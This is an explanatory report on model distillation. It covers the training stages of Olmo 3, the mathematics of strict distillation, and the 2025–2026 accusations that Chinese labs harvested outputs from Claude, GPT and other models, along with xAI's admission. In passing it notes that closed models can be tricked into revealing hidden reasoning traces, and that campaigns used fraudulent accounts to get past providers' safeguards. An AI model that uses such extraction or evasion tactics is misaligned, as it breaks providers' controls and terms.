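# Whether follower AI labs depend on distilling frontier models' outputs

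## What does it mean for one lab to learn from another lab's model?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It produces an answer, a proof or a piece of software by picking one token after another. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable of these models. These companies are called frontier labs, and their best models are called frontier models. A follower is any developer, in China or elsewhere, whose best model trails them. Followers can put questions to a frontier model, keep the replies and train their own model on them. Most people now call this distillation. The model that produces the replies is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

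Leading American labs accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models on an industrial scale, and researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. They disagree partly because the word covers several different operations, done at different stages of building a model.

### Where another model's outputs can enter

Most labs keep their training data and methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The largest has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by frontier standards. But it went through the usual training stages, and anyone can look up which other models' outputs were used to train it.

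Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. It starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that comes next in a large body of text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, including web pages, academic papers and code. A lab can add synthetic text at this stage, for instance by having an existing model rewrite web pages as questions and answers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used only natural text in pretraining and added synthetic text in the next stage.

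That stage, mid-training, continues the same next-token training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of what came before. It is also where Olmo 3 trains on other models' outputs in bulk. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages, and two more OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, wrote out step-by-step reasoning on maths and programming problems. During mid-training, the smaller Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on the institute's suite of maths tests. The gain shows how much a lab can change a model with a comparatively small amount of well-chosen text, but it does not isolate the effect of the other models' outputs, because the mixture also included web pages and scientific papers.

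The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on example responses, about 2.25 million of them in Olmo 3's case. Training still raises the probability of the next token, but that token now belongs to a good answer. People used to write most of these answers. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the later stages of training, Nathan Lambert, one of Olmo 3's core contributors, judges that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones at this stage. The datasets have grown accordingly. Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

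Much of that growth comes from reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its answer, often thousands of tokens in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again. The trace is the valuable part of an example for a student model learning to reason, because the answer alone to a maths problem gives it very little to imitate. Frontier labs now mostly hide their models' traces or show only a summary. According to Lambert, developers can get around this by tricking a closed model into revealing its trace or by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and which outputs the whole trace. Ettinger and colleagues used open-weight models, taking their SFT traces largely from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek R1, both Chinese.

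In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the student now produces the text itself. It attempts the same problem several times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Suppose the student tries a sum eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. When a program can do the checking, as in maths and much of coding, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

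A teacher can still contribute here in two ways. First, it can supply solved examples, called cold-start data. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the student learns nothing from them, so a lab may first fine-tune the student on solved examples until it succeeds at least some of the time. Second, a teacher can grade attempts. No program can check whether a conversational answer is good, so for such tasks Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B read Olmo 3's attempts and give each a score between 0 and 1. This is appealing because, by Lambert's estimates, a model's preference judgement costs less than a cent, while a human's costs between $1 and $10 or more. The student must still generate the attempts itself, which for the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly five times as much computing as the training updates did.

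### Matching probabilities and copying text

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used the term in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* for compressing a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one that takes less computation to run. They trained the small network to match the full set of probabilities that the large one assigned, including the probabilities of wrong answers. In their example, a good classifier will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The ratio between those two probabilities contains information about how the large network generalises.

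An invented example with three tokens shows the difference for a language model. After the text "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives 90% to "Canberra", 9% to "Sydney" and 1% to "banana". Student A gives exactly the same probabilities. Student B also gives 90% to "Canberra" but swaps the other two, giving 1% to "Sydney" and 9% to "banana".

If training uses only the teacher's text, the example reads "Canberra", and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to that token. This comes to 0.105 for both students, so the example does nothing to tell them apart. Strict distillation takes the penalty for all three tokens and weights each by the teacher's probability:

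loss = −[0.90 × ln p(Canberra) + 0.09 × ln p(Sydney) + 0.01 × ln p(banana)]

Student A now scores 0.36 and student B 0.53, and training will push B towards the teacher's output, in which Sydney is the more likely wrong answer. A real model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and training makes this comparison at every position in the text.

The small probabilities are often too small to affect the loss much. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the distribution by dividing the network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At T = 2 the teacher's 90, 9 and 1% become about 70, 22 and 7%. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's flattened probabilities. In another run Hinton and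 colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. The student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3".

An outsider who uses Claude or GPT sends a request through the company's application programming interface (API) and gets back text, without these probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, states that strict distillation is not possible from API models because they do not expose the right information. Lambert also mentions in the lecture that token-by-token matching requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, which models from different labs generally do not do.

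The outside lab does ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text from another lab's model. Researchers call this training on synthetic data, and the Interconnects essay argues that this term describes current practice better than "distillation" does.

The two methods are still mathematically related. Write q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. Lambert shows that the average loss on text from the teacher, H(q, p), splits into two parts:

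H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) depends only on the teacher, so training cannot change it. Training can only reduce D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. Someone who asked the Australian question a thousand times would get "Canberra" about 900 times, "Sydney" about 90 and "banana" about 10, and training on all thousand replies would give the student nearly the same target as the strict method. Sampling that heavily at every position of every text would be too expensive for anyone. Ettinger and colleagues collected at most 16 responses per problem for one of their coding sets. The outsider's student therefore trains on a sparse sample of what the strict method would have given it in full, and it needs far more text to compensate.

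### A lab's own models and a rival's

Inside a single company neither obstacle applies, and distillation is routine. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, an example that Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, used to make the point that the technique is not inherently nefarious. (Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

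DeepSeek, one of the accused Chinese developers, also distils its own models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes training separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one general model, the student. The method is called on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the expert supplies a probability for each token in it. If the student gave a token 20% and the expert gives it 60%, training makes the token more likely; if the expert gives it 2%, training makes it less likely. The student in effect gets a grade on every token, whereas a judge used over an API would return one score for the whole attempt.

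The dispute is about distilling another developer's model in breach of its terms of service. American labs' terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. Toner notes that academics distil commercial models all the time, and that the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each concluded that the Chinese developers were distilling their models to build commercial competitors, which she describes as a breach of contract. Enforcement has been uneven. According to the Interconnects essay, academics and small open-model developers in the United States worried a good deal about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, but this worry faded during 2024 after no lab had acted against any of them.

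### Use, contribution and necessity

"This lab depends on distillation" can mean that the lab trains on another lab's outputs at all (use), that its model is better as a result (contribution), or that it could not have made comparable progress otherwise (necessity). These claims need different evidence. The lab that owns the original model can establish use from its own account records. Showing contribution requires comparing a model trained with the outputs to one trained without them, which normally only the lab developing the new model can do. Showing necessity also requires knowing what else that lab could have done.

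Olmo 3 is a good test case because its developers, Ettinger and colleagues, acknowledge using other models' outputs and published many of the comparisons. One candidate for mid-training was SwallowMath, a set of mathematical web pages that Meta's Llama models had rewritten. In a short trial run, it raised scores on two standard maths tests, MATH and GSM8K, by 16.0 and 24.5 points. But the data came with Llama's licence restrictions, so the developers gave the same instructions to Qwen3 and made their own version, which raised the scores by 18.5 and 27.4 points. Their dataset was also larger, at 5.6 billion tokens against 3.6 billion, so the result doesn't show that Qwen3 is the better teacher. It does show that Llama's outputs, though they helped a lot, could be replaced with another model's. A similar replacement for a coding dataset produced only about half the original's gain in a trial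 with 5 billion tokens, and overtook the original only when the trial used 12.5 billion.

Training on another model's outputs can even make a model worse. At a later stage, the team took a 7-billion-parameter development version that had already been through SFT and fine-tuned it further on traces from Qwen3 32B. Its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When the team instead trained the model to prefer those same traces to much worse answers from a tiny Qwen3 model, the average rose from 70.3 to 72.9. Both cases used the same number of traces from Qwen3 32B, so Alibaba could not have told them apart by counting traces.

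This evidence doesn't settle whether a lab needs a teacher model at all. The maths experiment replaced one teacher with another, so it didn't test training without one. Even Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a variant that skips the example answers and goes straight from base model to reinforcement learning, starts from a base model whose mid-training included other models' traces.

The public evidence about Chinese labs is much thinner than this. Toner calls the evidence that they distil American models strong, but says the size of the boost is unclear from public information. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they stay close behind. She adds that it cannot copy a model wholesale, though it can let developers speed up or skip parts of the work. The Interconnects essay takes at face value Anthropic's count of 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges with Claude (an exchange is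 one request and its response) and still predicts a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. This is an informed guess from someone who builds such datasets, and only DeepSeek could run the comparison needed to check it.

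## Which labs have been accused, and on what evidence?

By October 2026, American companies and agencies had publicly accused eight Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Z.ai (Zhipu), StepFun, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Most of the published evidence comes from the American companies' own account records. These records show what a lab collected, but whether it trained on the outputs or gained from them has to be inferred.

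### The first accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on maths and coding tests, apparently at very low cost. Later that month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence but did not publish any. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. If the report is accurate, it shows that these people had access to OpenAI's models, but not that they worked for DeepSeek or that the data was used for distillation.

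Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes passages from a letter OpenAI sent on 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on competition with China. In them, OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. OpenAI also says Chinese developers have moved from extracting reasoning traces to longer pipelines, in which they generate synthetic data, clean it on a large scale and use it for a form of preference training. OpenAI's servers handle only the requests and replies, so it must have inferred the later steps from the pattern of requests or learned of them from another source.

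DeepSeek gave its fullest answer before the letter, in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, along with the reviewers' questions and DeepSeek's replies. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said the underlying base model was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. But it conceded that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature that he could not be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' replications made it unlikely that DeepSeek had needed them.

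DeepSeek's denial is specific and appears in a reviewed paper, which is more than any other accused company has offered. But the reviewers did not get to inspect the training data, so readers still have to trust DeepSeek. The denial covers copied reasoning examples and pretraining, while some later accusations concern other things, such as legal tasks and creative writing.

### Anthropic's counts

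Anthropic published the first counts eleven days after OpenAI's letter. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three labs reached it through resellers, using about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent.

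Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

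DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, as a judge does in reinforcement learning. They also asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to produce inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Few ordinary customers would want thousands of these. If Anthropic describes its records correctly, the evidence of access is strong, and the evidence that the outputs were intended for training is fairly strong.

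There is much less evidence about how much the labs benefited. Anthropic writes that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it doesn't compare models trained with and without Claude's outputs. Anthropic makes this claim while arguing for export controls on chips, which it has consistently supported. That is a reason to want such a comparison, though it doesn't make the claim false.

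The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He blamed actors "principally based in China" but, as Even Keel News (2026) points out, named no company. TechRadar reported that a State Department cable to American diplomats did mention DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The memo was rather cautious about how much distillation helps. The White House said that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost (quoted in Lebovic, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, 2026). Kratsios also argued that the abilities gained may not last as American labs get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns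 to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lebovic thinks distilled models were inferior until a few months earlier but no longer consistently are, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If he is right, that could mean distillation transfers more than the White House allowed, or that Z.ai did good work of its own.

In June Anthropic wrote to the Senate about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. It counted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that at that volume "the goal was clearly replication". It is hard to be that sure from volume alone, because a large company whose engineers use Claude to write software will also send an enormous number of requests.

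### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the world, on 16 July 2026. Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but outperformed the other models it had tested. Six days later Kratsios posted on X that "we have information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but he did not say what the information was.

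Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, which leaves 37 days, but nobody could use the model for part of that time. Anthropic had suspended it worldwide by 23 June, after Washington blocked foreign access, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. It was therefore first available for two weeks at most. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also mentions in passing that Anthropic launched the model with measures against distillation attempts. Those measures may well have let some requests through.

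Pretraining is too slow to fit into this 37-day window. DeepSeek spent nearly two months pretraining V3, a smaller model than K3. A larger cluster of chips would have been faster, but Moonshot also had to fine-tune K3, test it and prepare the release in the same period. It had almost certainly finished most of K3's pretraining before it could query Fable.

Fable's outputs could still have reached K3 in the later stages of training, through supervised fine-tuning, cold-start data, the grading of its attempts and perhaps the last part of mid-training. A lab that has its questions and software ready can collect replies within days and fine-tune on them soon after, and it can switch to a new model as a grader in the middle of reinforcement learning. MiniMax changed its target within 24 hours, which suggests that these pipelines adapt quickly. Fable's outputs could have improved how K3 handled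 particular kinds of task, but most of what K3 knew must have come from elsewhere, possibly including older Claude models, which were available early enough to contribute at any stage.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about Fable in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They write that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3, and that it has used American models for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and maths, which are the uses that are possible given the dates.

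Anthropic, the company best placed to confirm the claim, has not clearly done so. Two days after the advisory, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of these exchanges to train its models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period and says the vast majority went to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. It also mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, but the only attempt on Fable it describes is Z.ai's. Kratsios may have had information that Anthropic chose not to publish, but the public case that K3 learned from Fable consists of an official's statement and a sentence in an advisory.

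OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI had found a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began on 1 July and ended on 28 July, when OpenAI finished shutting it down. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests of this type from more than 4,000 users at the peak on 24 and 25 July, and later found similar requests from more than 15,000 users.

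Business Today suggests that this activity may have helped to train K3, but the dates make that doubtful for most of it. Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema”* reports that the campaign started slowly and peaked eight days after K3's release. Traces collected in late July could only have gone into a later model. OpenAI's attribution is also partial. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, and that it tied only a core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI has described an attempt to get at reasoning traces, which is not evidence that K3 trained on them.

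### Is distillation "the core" of these firms' strategy?

In the September advisory, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI make the strongest claim of any accuser. They write that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of AI development at six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They also assess that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

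Their stated reason is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They do not report how any model scores with and without American outputs, or what share of its training data those outputs make up. They also write that distillation brings "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs, but estimate neither. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, from 26 October, also notes that the disclosures so far do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

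The scale of collection cannot replace these measurements. The Olmo 3 experiments showed that the same number of traces can help or harm a model. A lab can also run a large and sophisticated collection effort while putting much more work into its own development. The published volumes also differ too much between companies to support a single verdict. Anthropic's February count of exchanges for MiniMax was almost 90 times its count for DeepSeek, and nobody has published a count for StepFun.

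Part of what the agencies describe isn't distillation either. They say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve its own internal software. This may have helped MiniMax a good deal, but the benefit didn't depend on training models on the output. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially, so it is hard to describe using that model as extracting a restricted capability.

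The list for DeepSeek has a worse problem. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled data from twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve did not exist by then:

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March 2025, in experimental form |
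| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

The last three also fall after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated models that DeepSeek later released under the same names, including a new R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 later that year. In that case, most of the list makes sense and only the end of the period is wrong. But they describe R1 as "released in early 2025", and in the same passage they attack the cost figure from the original V3. Only the oldest models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have been used to train the original V3 and R1.

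These dates are in version 1.0 of the advisory. Outside readers cannot check most of the advisory, so they have to judge its reliability from the parts they can check. The dates don't show that DeepSeek is innocent, and the agencies may hold classified evidence that they could not publish.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure does leave out data costs. DeepSeek's V3 report says it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Many people quoted it as the whole cost of the model, which DeepSeek had not claimed.

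The advisory also may not be fully independent of the companies' accusations. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, says OpenAI and Anthropic heavily championed the investigation. In June the White House had also told government agencies to work with private companies against distillation. The agencies may well have relied on the companies' records, in which case the advisory and the companies' reports are partly the same evidence.

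### The September counts and Z.ai

Anthropic's report of 10 September contains the largest counts so far and much more detail about what they include. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, an average of about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million. It attributes over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July (about 860,000 a day), over 3.4 million to Z.ai in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. Because the periods differ, the totals can't be used to rank the labs by how much they rely on Claude. Alibaba's 151 million overlaps in time with the 28.8 million from the June letter, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice.

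An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Z.ai used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured. Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model design and to help build tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, like Moonshot, passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as its own. Each of those requests adds to the count whether or not DeepSeek kept it for training.

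The counts can also be too low. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes the purpose was to collect the customers' exchanges. Such traffic comes from real users asking their own questions, so it is much harder to recognise as collection for training.

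The report is more specific about training use than the February one. Anthropic states that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It does not publish the underlying records, but its account of SenseTime suggests how it could know about a lab's training. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. An engineer who uses Claude this way sends Anthropic both the code and a description of the training. In some of these cases, Anthropic may well have direct evidence that a lab trained on Claude's outputs, not only that it collected them.

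Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in the targeted skills from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, but it gives no figures. Such a result would show how much the exchanges could improve a model when Anthropic does the training, which leaves open how much Alibaba or DeepSeek gained from them.

Z.ai is the most interesting case for this question. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and greatly expanded the post-training. By Z.ai's account, then, everything new in GLM-5.3 came from the stages where a teacher's outputs are easiest to use. The company had collected Claude's reasoning in June and July, so the timing is consistent with its use in that training. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are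 siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' further claim that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled data from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning. Anthropic also names Opus 4.8.

The alleged distillation also matches the skills Z.ai set out to improve in GLM-5.3, coding and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers wrote security exercises before the release and had another American lab's best model solve them, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. It says they had first tried Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own restricted model, Claude Mythos, in hacking ability.

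If Anthropic's account is right, this is the best circumstantial evidence any accuser has offered that distillation helped a lab. But the same stages include Z.ai's own reinforcement learning, which might explain the improvement with little help from Claude. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at what it does, having worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry.

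Anthropic again accused Z.ai on 12 October, saying it had attempted to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic made the accusation in a statement mainly about new safeguards that it says have sharply reduced the collection of Claude's reasoning. The report gives no new exchange count for Z.ai.

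### The replies

Apart from DeepSeek's exchange with the Nature reviewers, the accused companies have mostly said nothing. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September report, according to the Reuters account carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop about K3, and had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusation when The Register covered it. This silence is weak evidence either way, because a company under threat of sanctions has good reasons to keep quiet whether or not the accusation is true.

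China's Ministry of Commerce has responded on the labs' behalf. On 27 July, a spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reported that on 9 September the ministry called the advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

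The ministry's claim about American developers is true at least of Olmo 3, which trained on traces from Qwen and DeepSeek models. But those were open-weight models, released for others to use. The Chinese labs are accused of using false accounts to access closed models, in violation of the terms of service, and the ministry did not respond to any of the evidence about the accounts.

The spokesperson also complained that Washington ignores how soon Chinese frontier models are released after American ones. The argument seems to be that a lab that releases a model within weeks of its rival's cannot have copied it. This is a good argument against the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that Fable's outputs were used in the last stages of training, which can take as little as a few weeks.

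Some American companies objected too. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They asked policymakers not to confuse a normal development technique with the unauthorised taking of data, and to deal with such taking through targeted legal and commercial measures. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Meta releases such models, so both have interests of their own. The signatories disputed the remedy but did not claim that the Chinese labs were innocent.

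The main allegations are as follows. "General denial" refers to the statements by the Chinese government above.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Volume | Teacher | Evidence published, and what it bears on | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | No count | GPT models | Statement to the press; unnamed sources on API traffic (access) | DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples |
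| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek and others | No count | GPT models | Description of methods in a letter to Congress (access, some training use) | General denial |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 150,000; 3.4 million; 13 million exchanges | Claude | Summary of account metadata, request content and timing (access, intended training use) | General denial |
| 23 April 2026 | White House | Unnamed, mostly in China | No count | American frontier models | Official statement (access) | General denial |
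| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges | Claude | Account and exchange counts (access) | General denial |
| 22 July 2026 | White House | Moonshot | No count | Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed information (training use asserted) | Ministry: no actual evidence |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies | Millions of exchanges | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Agencies' assessment, with lists of models (training use and benefit asserted) | Ministry: groundless |
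| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi; also SenseTime and MiniMax | 151 million; 23 million; 12.1 million; 3.4 million; 0.4 million exchanges; no count for the last two | Claude, mainly Opus | Description of accounts and data pipelines (access, training use) | Alibaba: none immediately |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot | Up to 16,000 requests on the peak days | GPT models | Request patterns, with partial attribution (access) | None when first reported |
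| 12 October 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | No new count | Claude | Company statement (attempted training use) | None immediately |

As far as Caixin's account goes, none of the accusers has tested this evidence by suing the labs. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that the American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A trial might have forced the accusers to produce their logs and the labs to produce their training data.

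## Do followers outside China also train on rivals' outputs?

Some do. In April 2026 Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his AI company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. In July Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, disclosed that it had begun fine-tuning its own model on a Chinese model's outputs.

Commentators often compare such cases with the accusations against Chinese developers. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing "goes both ways". That is true, but "borrowing" covers three practices that differ in what the follower gets and whether it has permission.

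A follower can train on the outputs of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, but it gets only text, and it breaks the owner's terms if it is building a competitor. It can also train on the outputs of an open-weight model that it runs on its own computers. The licence usually allows this, and the follower also gets the full reasoning trace and the probabilities that strict distillation needs. A follower can also download an open model's parameters and continue training them, which saves the cost of pretraining a new model.

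### xAI and OpenAI's models

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined xAI's founder, Elon Musk, in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI becoming a for-profit company. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own* gives the exchange as closely as its reporter could transcribe it. Musk defined distillation as using one AI model to train another. Savitt asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI, and Musk replied that generally all the AI companies do. When Savitt said that this was a yes, Musk answered "Partly." Later, according to a Reuters account quoted by TechRound, he told the court that it is "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI".

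Musk's admission doesn't establish which version of Grok, xAI's model, learned from which OpenAI model, when, or from how much data. "Partly" could mean that OpenAI's outputs made up part of the training data, or only that the answer to the question was partly yes. His definition is also broad enough to include using GPT to grade Grok's attempts during reinforcement learning. "Validate" might not involve training at all, since a lab can compare its model's answers with a rival's without training on either.

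OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published in August, explains why the company would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that Musk's company SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI writes that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, and that xAI's own terms are similar. OpenAI is inferring the breach from the practice Musk admitted to in the reported exchange, and the inference is probably right. It would be wrong only if xAI had used nothing but OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which came out two years after xAI started.

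The public evidence about Chinese labs includes large counts of exchanges but almost no admissions. The head of xAI made an admission about his company under oath and against his own interest, but OpenAI's post gives no count of exchanges. His testimony is therefore better evidence that a lab trained on a rival's outputs than most of what the accusers have published about China, but worse evidence of scale.

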